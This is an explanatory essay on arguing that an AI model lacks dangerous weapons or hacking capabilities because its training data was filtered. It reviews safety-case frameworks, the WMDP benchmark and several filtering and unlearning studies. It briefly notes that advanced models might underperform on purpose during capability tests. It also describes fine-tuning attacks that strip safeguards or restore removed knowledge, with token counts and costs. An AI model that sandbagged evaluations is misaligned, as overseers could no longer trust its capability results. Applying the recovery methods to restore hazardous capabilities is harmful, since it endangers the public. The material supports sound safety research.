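# Arguing that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability from what its training data contained

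## What an inability argument from training data claims

Developers of AI models sometimes argue that a model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems because they removed hazardous content from its training data. Hazardous content is text or code that would materially help someone cause mass harm, such as details of weapon production or of exploit development (writing programs that take advantage of software flaws). The developers reason that a language model gets its knowledge from its training data, so a model that was never trained on hazardous knowledge should not have it. A recent example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, a large open model whose developer removed hacking data. The conclusion rests on several assumptions that are easy to confuse with one another, and safety engineering offers a way to separate them.

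A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice developed in energy, petrochemicals and transport. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces it to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics doubted that checking a design against fixed rules led people to examine whether the whole system was safe. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, so the system counts as unsafe until the argument convinces its reviewers. Buhl and colleagues suggest that one for an AI model might contain an objective (such as keeping the yearly probability of an event that kills 1,000 people or more below one in ten million), a scope that states who can use the model and how, a hierarchy of claims, and evidence for each claim. The paper also notes a long-standing criticism that safety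 cases can give false assurance, and acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence on how well the method works.

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sorted the possible arguments that an AI system is safe into four kinds, which they illustrated with a robber who might steal a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber is an infant who cannot walk. In a control argument, the robber could take the diamond if free, but is held behind prison walls. In a trustworthiness argument, the robber could take the diamond at any time but reliably won't, perhaps because of a firm commitment to the law. In a deference argument, a security manager of proven judgement vouches that the diamond is safe, and in the AI version the manager is itself an AI system.

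Inability is the only one of the four arguments that doesn't rely on external controls, the model's good behavior or a trusted adviser. It has to hold for AI systems, as Clymer and colleagues put it, "even if they were open-sourced and all restrictions were removed". They rate it as potentially very strong evidence, but say it does not scale. A system able to automate half of the cognitive work in a large economy would probably have some dangerous abilities too. Filtering the training data is an attempt to get around this by making a model that is generally capable but lacks specific dangerous knowledge. The question is then how long that lack of knowledge can prevent harm.

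### Where a filter fits into training

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes until the network predicts text well. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a sequence that starts with developers collecting and cleaning raw data. Pretraining then runs the model over a very large amount of text, which gives it broad knowledge. Post-training refines the model with worked examples and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a reward signal strengthens whatever succeeded. Many developers now add a stage between the two, called mid-training, which *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes as building up chosen abilities, such as mathematics and coding, while keeping the general ones. Each stage has its own data, so a developer can filter the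 data at each stage.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) illustrates the scale of the data used to train one model, Beam. The web data began as 245 billion pages, and pretraining ran over 23.8 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). The data mixture (the proportions in which training samples each source) was about 35% English web text, 35% code and 24% science and technical material. Mid-training came in two rounds. Post-training generated more than 100 million practice attempts at tasks and ended with distillation, in which the final model was trained on the outputs of two teacher models, one strong at tasks and one specialised in safety.

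Reflection also filtered its pretraining data for safety. The company says it removed duplicates, sexual material and sensitive personal information, and left detection tailored to individual harms for future training. A developer can therefore truthfully report that it filtered its data for safety and still have no basis for an inability argument about weapons. Reflection defends Beam's release by arguing that the model adds no material risk beyond comparable open models, and does not make an inability argument.

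### Failed tests and missing data

People may believe that a model cannot do something because it failed when tested, or because its training data lacked what it would have needed. Clymer and colleagues base their standard inability argument on testing. A red team, people who play the attacker, lists the ways an unrestricted model could lead to catastrophe. It then designs proxy tasks, harmless stand-ins chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the real tasks. One sample task is to score above 50% on a set of questions about bioweapon development. The model must still fail the proxy tasks after the developer trains it on demonstrations of them.

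The difficulty is elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. A model may fail a test because it lacks the capability or because the tester made too little effort to draw it out, and Clymer and colleagues add that more advanced systems might underperform on purpose. The red team must also have thought of roughly the same strategies as real attackers would.

This structure does not involve training data. An argument from data starts instead with the cause of the ability, and it looks attractive because nobody has to imagine every attack in advance. But it commits the developer to five claims about the model's history and future that passing or failing a test does not settle.

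1. **The record of the corpus is complete.** The corpus is all the data a model trains on, at every stage. Its provenance, the record of where each piece came from and what happened to it, has to cover everything, because a filter cannot act on data that it never received.
2. **The filter removed the hazardous content.** The usual measure is filter recall, the share of hazardous content that the filter catches. High recall is easy to get by deleting half of biology, so the developer has to separate a forget domain, the subject to keep out, from a retain domain, everything the model should still know.
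3. **The capability depends on that content.** The model must have no other route to the ability, such as working it out from harmless textbooks.
4. **No later training stage supplies it.** Mid-training adds fresh documents. Post-training often adds synthetic data, which another AI model wrote or rewrote, and reinforcement learning can reward a skill that no document taught.
5. **The ignorance lasts in use.** Users hand models documents, connect them to search tools and, where they can, train them further.

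All five premises have to hold, as a small example shows. A developer wants a model that cannot explain how to open a certain make of safe without the combination, so it filters out the few hundred documents that describe the trick. If a supplier included a batch of scanned trade magazines that nobody recorded, the filter never ran on them, and the model learns the trick there. If the record is complete, one forum thread in Portuguese might still pass the filter because it refers to the safe by a nickname. Even if every such document is gone, the corpus still contains the lock's patent and plenty of ordinary mechanics, from which a model that reasons well may derive the method. If it can't, an older model that knows the method may write the locksmithing exercises for post-training and include the method in an answer. If the developer prevents that too, a user can paste the service manual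 into the prompt. In each case only one premise is false, but the model can still explain how to open the safe.

If the five premises are independent and a reviewer is 95% sure of each, the reviewer should be only about 77% sure that all five are true (0.95 to the fifth power). At 99% each, the figure is about 95%. The remainder is the probability that the argument offers no support. The probability of a catastrophe is lower, since the model may lack the ability for some other reason and most users don't want to hurt anyone. Still, meeting a risk objective of one in ten million a year would require a lot of other evidence.

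The premises also come in degrees. No filter removes every hazardous sentence from trillions of tokens, so in practice a developer claims that too little remains to matter, and then has to state how much would matter. Likewise, "lasts in use" can only mean that the inability lasts against an attacker with a stated amount of skill, data and computing power.

### Why developers want the argument

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for developers of advanced AI. Its *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) defines capability limitation mitigations as measures that change a model's training or weights and are meant to keep it from ever having "knowledge or abilities that could enable harm". Data filtering is the main example. The others are unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model after training, and distillation into a specialised model that lacks knowledge of a dangerous subject.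 The Forum treats these measures separately from training a model to refuse, monitoring what users do, and controlling who gets access, which all leave the ability in place and try to stop its use.

For a model that stays on the developer's own servers, filtering is one safeguard among several, but it still has some appeal because a user who persuades the model not to refuse can extract less. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) lists OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic among the developers that have begun filtering pretraining data, and says the critical difficulty is getting good labels at scale.

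The case is much stronger for an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes the control a developer loses over such a model. A user can switch off any filter outside the model. Fine-tuning, meaning further training on a small set of examples, can remove refusals, and people have already made thousands of open text models with their safeguards disabled in this way. The developer also cannot take back a release. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company restored the earlier version. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month.

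A model that never learned a capability because its training data was filtered still lacks that capability when its weights are released. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls measures of this kind "uniquely durable" because no later user can reactivate a capability the model never learned. A later user can still teach the capability from scratch, however, and Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. Developers can hope for tamper resistance, which means that an attacker would need substantial resources to train the missing capability into the model. The best-known experimental support comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models on filtered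 data and then tried to teach them what the filter had removed.

Even the argument's supporters qualify some of its premises. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model may combine harmless pieces of knowledge into a dangerous whole, for instance general chemistry with unrelated optimisation techniques, which casts doubt on premise 3. It adds that anyone can get around filtering by supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt or through fine-tuning, which casts doubt on premise 5. Tse and colleagues say that research has not yet established which training content leads to which capabilities. Both recommend combining filtering with other safeguards. That advice is hard to follow for an open-weight model, because the Forum's members say they rely more heavily on safeguards applied after deployment, and many of those don't carry over to a downloaded copy.

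### What WMDP-Bio measures

Researchers most often check whether filtering worked by giving the model a multiple-choice test. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of questions on biology, chemistry and computer security that cost over $200,000 to write. Each question has four choices, so random guessing scores 25%. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 questions, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). They cover topics such as the history of bioweapons, how to reconstruct viruses, research that makes pathogens more transmissible, and the viral vectors used in gene therapy.

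The WMDP benchmark is a proxy by design, because a public exam in bioweapon production would itself be hazardous. Li and colleagues instead wrote questions on knowledge that comes before the dangerous kind, is closely related to it or forms one component of it, and had experts remove anything too sensitive. They then used 122 of the removed biology questions as a private check. Two models scored about as well on the private set as on the public one, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the public questions track knowledge of more dangerous facts, but it comes from only two models and covers only facts tested by multiple choice.

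The multiple-choice format also lets a model score well without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%, far above chance. When they dropped every question that three other models could guess from the answer choices alone, 868 questions remained. They also note that real assistance with a weapon may require abilities the quiz doesn't test, such as interpreting images and using tools over many steps.

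Li and colleagues hold that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help, while a model with a high score may still be unable to put its facts together in the right order. High scores are now common. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives four open models scores between 78% and 86%. A low score is more useful for an inability argument, but the standard quiz is closed-book, so it measures what a model can recall unaided. Someone planning a weapon could give the same model the relevant papers to read.

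## The case that filtered data leaves a model durably ignorant

Supporters of filtering accept that anyone can hand a model the relevant papers, but they argue that the model cannot by itself reveal what it never learned. Training a model to refuse, by contrast, leaves the dangerous knowledge in its weights. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a feed of short posts on the forum LessWrong, O'Brien gives this as the reason to look at filtering instead. O'Brien and colleagues report that within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, attackers can consistently undo even safeguards built to survive tampering. Each step is one update of the weights on a small batch of text.

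The strongest form of the argument is that helping with a weapon takes precise facts, which come from a small part of the training data that a developer can find and leave out. No prompt can then draw those facts out of the model, because it never learned them. An attacker with the weights can still train the model on the missing material, but has to collect it first, and the people who most need a model's help are the least able to do that. The argument also matters for safety cases, because a reviewer has good reason to think a model lacks the ability if it stays ignorant under heavy fine-tuning, but not if it merely refuses.

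These claims can be tested by training two models that differ only in whether their data was filtered. The model trained on filtered data should perform much worse on the forget domain and nearly as well on everything else, and an attacker should have to fine-tune it for a long time before it catches up.

### Deep Ignorance

*Deep Ignorance*, which O'Brien and colleagues first published in August 2025 and presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, is the most thorough public test of whether filtering training data leaves a model durably ignorant. To build their filter, the researchers started with 24,453 biology papers that the makers of the WMDP quiz had identified as close to bioweapons knowledge. They had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, extract technical terms from about 15,000 of these papers and then judge whether each term really pointed to biological risk. This produced a blocklist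 of 6,178 terms, including "filoviruses" and "replication capacity". The list has a provenance problem of its own because an AI model wrote it.

About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the corpus. The rest could go on to a classifier, a small language model that the researchers had fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents to estimate how likely a text was to contain the unwanted knowledge. The classifier removed a document if that estimate was above about 1%.

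The strong filter deleted every document the blocklist flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the documents in pretraining and 9.36% in mid-training. The weak filter did the same in pretraining, but in mid-training it kept flagged documents that the classifier judged acceptable, so it removed only 4.96%. On a labelled test set, the blocklist caught 98% of the unwanted documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were unwanted. Even with the classifier running in both stages, filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

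The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) from scratch on 550 billion tokens, including 50 billion in mid-training. The filtered models were trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one.

| Training data | WMDP-Bio, choices shown | WMDP-Bio, choices hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
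| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

In the version with hidden choices, the researchers don't show the model the four answers together. They calculate the probability it assigns to each one and count the most probable as its answer. The filtered models score close to the 25% expected from guessing in this version. They score nine or ten points above chance when the choices are shown, though some of that may come from spotting implausible options. The researchers also ruled out the possibility that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models arose because filtering had removed quiz-like text and left the models bad at quizzes. They fine-tuned the unfiltered and the weakly filtered model on nearly 99,000 other multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two points, and the gap remained.

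The researchers then attacked each model by training it on the 24,453 papers. This was a harsh test because the quiz questions came from the same collection. The filtered models resisted for the whole attack, which ran for 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues say this is more than ten times the resistance of the best safeguards added after training. The longest attack in the ten earlier papers they compare ran for 3,000 steps.

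The main alternative to filtering was circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal signals whenever a forbidden subject comes up. It did slightly better than filtering on the quiz with answer choices shown. But fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly disabled it, while the filtered models' scores did not change. This may be the paper's most practical result for open-weight models, because people often fine-tune them for harmless reasons, and a safeguard they can disable by accident offers little protection. The two methods also work well together, since circuit breaking, unlike filtering, can stop a model from using hazardous text pasted into the prompt.

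O'Brien and colleagues call 300 million tokens a modest amount in absolute terms, because anyone equipped to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run thousands more. They expect the data to be the attacker's bottleneck, but say nobody has studied how the effort of building a hazardous dataset relates to what a model learns from it. They also acknowledge that their models had no chat training and that they tested dangerous knowledge only with multiple-choice questions.

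They also did not measure how well the filter worked on the actual corpus, because labelling enough of it was too hard. Instead, they infer that recall was high enough because the models scored near chance. That is sensible science, but it is awkward for an inability argument, which would be circular if it then used the clean corpus as evidence that the models lack the ability.

Another result limits how far this view applies. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from an earlier study, one trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. When the prompt contained a series of examples of harmful compliance, the filtered model scored 0.85 for harmful answers and the unfiltered one 0.67. The researchers suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge confined to a few documents, but fails for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply, which a model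 can pick up from almost anything.

### A smaller effect at Anthropic

In the same month, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) described a similar experiment at Anthropic, which targeted information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers compared six ways of detecting harmful documents, from matching a list of names to asking a large model. They had no labelled documents to test these methods on, so they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to write some. The harmless examples were its answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions, and the harmful ones were answers to WMDP questions from a version of the model without refusals.

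Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also the best detector, with an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged documents that really are harmful, and a perfect detector scores 1. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over a whole pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so the team used a far smaller fine-tuned model that scored 0.94.

They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, with equal numbers of examples. Filtering lowered accuracy on the WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. The margin above chance therefore shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8, which is the "33%" reduction reported in the post's summary. Scores for prose, code, general knowledge, and chemistry and biology did not drop significantly. The mathematics results were too noisy to support strong conclusions.

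On the same measure, the weak filter in *Deep Ignorance* halved the margin with choices shown, and the strong one cut it by about 42%. The Anthropic result therefore points in the same direction but is weaker, and its model had little dangerous knowledge to begin with, scoring only 33.7% on a four-choice quiz. Chen and colleagues did not try to fine-tune the knowledge back in, and list that as future work.

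The failure of one filter may be Chen and colleagues' most useful finding for judging other developers' claims. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet recheck what the small model flagged, and models trained on the resulting data did slightly better on weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real web pages differ from the synthetic documents on which they had tested the detectors. If so, an excellent F1 score on synthetic documents is little evidence of what a filter does to a real corpus.

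Both teams read samples of what their filters had flagged or removed, and the Anthropic team found that its sample matched what it wanted to remove. This kind of review can only reveal false alarms, because the documents a filter misses stay in the corpus, among billions of pages that nobody reads.

### Removing single tokens

Deleting whole documents is also imprecise. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2, a 2019 language model, learned some basic French from English pages that quoted French sentences. Removing every such sentence with a document filter would mean discarding much good English text. Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens instead.

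Small models have no measurable ability to help with weapons, so Rathi and Radford tried to make models forget medicine instead. Biology was the closest subject the models were meant to retain. They labeled tokens using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret, and marked a token as medical if it activated medical features. They used these labels to train a small classifier that could run over the whole corpus. They then tested two ways of filtering the medical tokens. In loss masking, the model still reads a medical token but isn't trained to predict it. Removal also replaces the token with a meaningless placeholder.

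Rathi and Radford measured ability mostly by loss, which is how badly a model predicts a text. In models of 521 million parameters, token filtering reduced ability in medicine as much as document filtering did, but reduced ability in biology less. They trained filtered models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared the computation used for each with what an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. At the largest size, the unfiltered model would need less than one seven-thousandth of the computation used for the model with token removal, and about one thirtieth of that used for the model with document filtering. Both gaps grew with model size.

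Up to 1.8 billion parameters, larger models did not learn more from the data that slipped past the filter, even though larger models generally need fewer examples to learn. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse, and that a capable enough model might learn a dangerous skill from a handful of missed samples. Their largest model is far too small to rule that out.

The filtered models also scored around chance on two medical exams. An AI judge rated the token-filtered models' written answers at least ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's, and one answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. This ignorance did not make the models harder to control. After the same refusal training, the model with medical tokens removed declined medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one.

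The fine-tuning results are more mixed. Rathi and Radford compared filtering with RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which scrambles a finished model's internal representation of a subject. To bring the largest model up to the unfiltered model's level in medicine, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. This advantage is much smaller than the one *Deep Ignorance* reports over circuit breaking, although the subject, the model size and the rival method all differ.

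Rathi and Radford also tested the effect of bad labels by flipping some of the classifier's labels at random. This made filtering much less effective, even when a low error rate rose only slightly. Still, the 7,000-fold result did not require perfect labels, since the classifier behind it disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold and deleting far more text, because a large model can relearn harmless subjects from what remains, though this somewhat reduces performance everywhere. Training token classifiers on coarser labels, with each token given the label of its whole document or sentence, made the filters only slightly worse.

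### Putting the knowledge where it can be deleted

Every filter misses some documents, and the model learns from those just as it does from any others. *Beyond Data Filtering* proposes a way to limit their effect. Before training starts, its method reserves a few percent of each layer of the network for the forget domain. When the model trains on a document labelled as part of that domain, only the reserved weights may change. On some of the documents labelled harmless, the reserved weights are switched off so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. Documents that are unlabelled or uncertain train the whole network as usual. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

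The method leaks surprisingly little during ordinary training on unlabelled text. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise, unlabelled documents on the same subject mostly change those weights too, apparently because the network already handles the subject there. In one experiment, researchers trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain, and left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the reserved weights were deleted, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen fewer than one million tokens of it. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all 144 million tokens. The leak also shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

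A second experiment removed knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, using labels from Wikipedia's own topic classifier. The labels were imperfect, as real ones would be, because documents labelled as chemistry or medicine contain a fair amount of biology. At equal general ability, the new method left the model knowing less biology than did either a filter that removed only biology articles or one that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. It needed about 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general ability. But it did not make the ignorance more durable than the filters did. An attacker needed about 92 million tokens to restore the biology, compared with 85 million and 92 million for the two filters and 13 million for RMU.

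Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, develop the same idea for a different purpose. They want to give virologists a model with virology knowledge and everyone else a model without it, from a single training run. Their network has a large core and a small added module for each sensitive subject. A virology text activates the core and the virology module, and it always updates the module but only sometimes updates the core. General text always updates the core, occasionally with a random module switched on so that the core works equally well with or without it. To serve a user, the developer switches on the modules that the user is allowed to use.

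In the main experiment, an 800-million-parameter model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Roland and colleagues report that this model, trained once, matched separately filtered models that would have taken five training runs, both in the abilities it kept and in those it lost. It also resisted a small fine-tuning attack of about half a million tokens nearly as well. When only part of the sensitive data was labeled, the modular method removed the unwanted abilities far better than filtering did. Its results stayed close to filtering's in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and for both methods the gap on the removed subjects widened with model size, as in Rathi and Radford's experiments.

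In an early test in the same paper, the researchers trained small models on children's stories and held back certain themes. A filtered model that had never seen a story about a deadline still predicted such stories as well as an unfiltered model that was 65% of the way through its training. Presumably it had learned most of what it needed to know about deadlines from the other stories. Removing documents removes only the knowledge that a model can't get from the rest of its data, and how much that is depends on the subject.

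Both methods also change what a developer can truthfully claim. The training data contains the hazardous material and the full network learned it, so the argument depends on the deletion rather than the data. Anyone who obtained the weights before the deletion would have the whole model.

### Training against the removed documents

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) use some of the filtered documents as negative examples instead of discarding them all. They removed the most medical documents from a web corpus, up to 20% of its tokens, and kept the top quarter of these. During pretraining, after every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step of gradient ascent, the reverse of normal training, on the negative examples to make the model worse at predicting medical text. Gradient ascent has a poor reputation as a way to make a finished model forget, because it tends to damage everything else. It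 did much less harm when mixed into pretraining, probably because ordinary training keeps repairing the useful abilities.

With filtering alone, a model of about one billion parameters needed 0.10 million tokens of fine-tuning on papers from PubMed, a database of medical research, to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. Adding suppression raised this to 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many. Token filtering required 0.23 million and RMU, an unlearning method, 0.15 million. The advantage of suppression over filtering grew with model size, from threefold at 113 million parameters. On medical exam questions, though, the token-filtered model matched the suppressed one by the end of a longer fine-tuning attack.

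Although the ratio is impressive, the absolute numbers are small. 100,000 tokens is roughly one novel, and two million is about twenty. Glarou and Jaggi make the same point, reporting that every method they tested failed and that the most resistant one lasted for only 0.010% of its pretraining tokens. These figures are far below the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, probably in part because the two papers measure recovery differently. Here, the attacker has to match an unfiltered model on medical papers. That model had learned from educational web pages, so it was no expert on medical papers, and an attacker who trains directly on them can match it by learning how they are usually written. *Deep Ignorance* uses a quiz, which requires particular facts that take longer to learn. An inability argument should therefore state what the attacker has to recover, because "durable" means little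 without it.

Labelling errors have two effects under suppression. The model still learns medicine from documents that the classifier misses, and the reverse steps can counteract this only if their effect spreads beyond the negative examples. Reverse training on web pages also made the model worse at PubMed papers and medical exams, which is evidence that the effect does spread. Flagging harmless documents by mistake does more damage than under plain filtering, because the model may lose those documents and also be trained against them. Glarou and Jaggi did not vary the classifier's quality, so the size of either effect is unknown.

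### What filtering costs

Filtering does little damage outside the forget domain, according to the published figures, though critics can object that doctors and vaccine makers also need knowledge of pathogens and that a filter can't distinguish their textbooks from an attacker's. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* lowered the average of four general tests by half a point and the score on MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, by 1.7 points. The weak filter appears to have improved the average by 1.8 points, but nearly all of that came from one test of predicting the last word of a passage, and the MMLU score was almost unchanged. Anthropic's filter caused no significant loss. Rathi and Radford found a slight loss in biology and none in other sciences or the humanities.

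These figures come despite the removal of many harmless documents. O'Brien and colleagues printed a random sample of the documents that their weak filter removed. It includes a report on oil prices during the Omicron wave of COVID-19, an encyclopedia entry on a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, a programmer's question about protecting code from copying, and a French translation exercise that mentions drought. A web corpus holds so much text that losing all these harmless documents can have little effect on a model.

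The sample also includes a review of possible infectious causes of Crohn's disease, a study of hepatitis B patients and an article on combining antibiotics. The reassuring averages are less helpful for judging the effect of removing documents like these. When O'Brien and colleagues measured harmless biology, they excluded the MMLU questions on virology and medical genetics because these overlap too much with WMDP. That was reasonable for their purpose, but the scores therefore cover subjects next to the forget domain and not legitimate work inside it, where the filter is meant to remove knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi found that the damage shrinks with distance from the forget domain. In their largest model, suppression raised the loss on medical exam answers by 4.09, on biology answers by 0.59 and on other subjects by 0.16.

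When a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can give the knowledge back to people who need it. Roland and colleagues propose switching on a module for those users. Rathi and Radford suggest releasing a filtered model to the public and a complete one to trusted users, and find that training the missing material back in takes fairly little compute. Neither idea works for an open-weight model, because everybody downloads the same file. A virologist can paste papers into the prompt or fine-tune the model, but so can an attacker. Filtering therefore hinders legitimate experts most when the model is open-weight, which is also when the safety argument for filtering is strongest.

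### The same tool in a censor's hands

A different objection concerns who chooses the forget domain. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position*, an ICML conference paper, that the methods that keep a model from giving dangerous answers work equally well for censorship. They count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as access to information, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see or contest it. Filtering pretraining data is the hardest of these methods to abuse, since it requires control of the whole training process and a great deal of computing power. They also consider it the most thorough, because a user can sometimes trick a model into discussing what it has learned to avoid, but not into recalling an event that its training data never mentioned.

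Ball and Hackemann cite a 2024 *Financial Times* report that Chinese AI companies already remove politically "problematic" material from their training data and build lists of forbidden keywords, the same technique as a biology blocklist. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, has produced a "mainstream values corpus" of approved text for training models. Because the Chinese government has shaped much of the text available in Simplified Chinese, Western models give censored answers when users write in it, even though their developers never intended this. Ball and Hackemann also see Chen and colleagues' work as a sign that filtering by meaning, and not just by keyword, is becoming easier.

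Ball and Hackemann ask for competing models, better auditing and more thought about misuse. They don't want alignment research to stop, and nothing in their argument suggests that a bioweapons filter is itself troubling censorship. But safety filtering is hard to audit, for good reasons. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents they had removed and blacked out the criteria in their published prompts so that no one could use them to find dangerous material. They also note that the large developers that mention filtering don't say precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. Outsiders who want to know whether a filter removed only weapons knowledge currently have to trust the developer.

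## The case that filtering only raises the cost of a capability

Even if a developer's filter worked exactly as described and outsiders had every reason to believe it, critics would still reject premise 5, that the model's ignorance lasts in use. Anyone who has the weights and the missing material can teach it to the model after release. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that, for biological models, filtering slows or deters adversaries but does not block them.

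On this view, filtering makes a dangerous capability slower and more expensive to acquire. That may be well worth doing, but it does not amount to inability. In Clymer and colleagues' diamond analogy, a filtered open-weight model would be like an infant whom any thief can teach to walk. A safety case would therefore have to include an estimate of how much it would cost to train the capability into the model.

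Supporters of filtering have sometimes claimed more than this. The University of Oxford's (2025) announcement of *Deep Ignorance* quoted co-author Stephen Casper as saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

### A test on proteins

The best evidence against that claim comes from protein language models. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and these models train on millions of such chains by predicting hidden amino acids. Biologists use them to predict how a mutation will change a protein or how the protein folds. Developers usually release these models with open weights and most often choose filtering as the safeguard. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) from the training data for that model, which is trained on genomes.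 ESM3's developers excluded many viral proteins from the training data for the open version of their protein model.

Earlier work had cast doubt on these filters. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, report that some of them fine-tuned Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans, and that it became better at predicting other such viruses it had not seen. Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that fine-tuning quickly restored excluded knowledge in some cases, and that a simple statistical probe could find signs of dual-use knowledge in a model's internal activity without retraining it. But without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, nobody could say how much capability the filter had removed or how much of it fine-tuning had restored.

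*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) supplied the comparison. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Oxford and elsewhere, trained 23 models from scratch using the design of ESM-2, a widely used protein model. The models came in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Every protein in the training data is labeled with the organism it came from, so the researchers could filter by label instead of relying on a classifier. Premise 2 is therefore close to true by construction, which makes the experiment a cleaner test of premise 5 than is possible with any text corpus.

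Each of the four filters removed everything that the narrower ones removed. The narrowest removed the virus families that infect humans, 0.11% of about 50 million proteins. The second removed all families that infect eukaryotes (0.26%), and the third removed all viruses (0.88%). The widest also removed non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones, which brought the total to 4.8%. At 3 billion parameters, the team trained only an unfiltered model and models with the two widest filters.

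Maiwald and colleagues then tested the models in three ways. They measured loss in predicting hidden amino acids on 5,161 viral and 3,000 non-viral proteins that the models had not trained on. They compared the models' rankings of mutations by effect with laboratory measurements from 31 viral and 186 non-viral experiments, where a correlation of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation. They also tested whether the models' internal activity reveals which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds.

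| Parameters | Rise in loss on viral proteins | Change in correlation for viral mutations | Computing cost of full recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 | under $0.15 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 | under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 | $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 | $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 | $47 to $79 |

The two middle columns compare models trained without any viral proteins to unfiltered models of the same size. The cost column is for the widest filter and for predicting proteins from bacterial and unclassified viruses, the ability that took the longest to recover in the larger models. It assumes that an Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, costs $4 an hour.

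The filter mainly harmed performance on viral proteins. On non-viral proteins, loss changed by no more than 0.008 at any size, and folding test results improved slightly at three of the five sizes. The damage to viral proteins grew with every step up in scale, as it had in Rathi and Radford's language models, because larger unfiltered models got much better at viral proteins while larger filtered models did not. Between the smallest and largest size, the filtered models made only 36% of the unfiltered models' gain on viral mutations, but 99% of their gain on non-viral ones. The mutation results are statistically significant only at the two largest sizes, and the team trained each model just once, so the exact figures could change.

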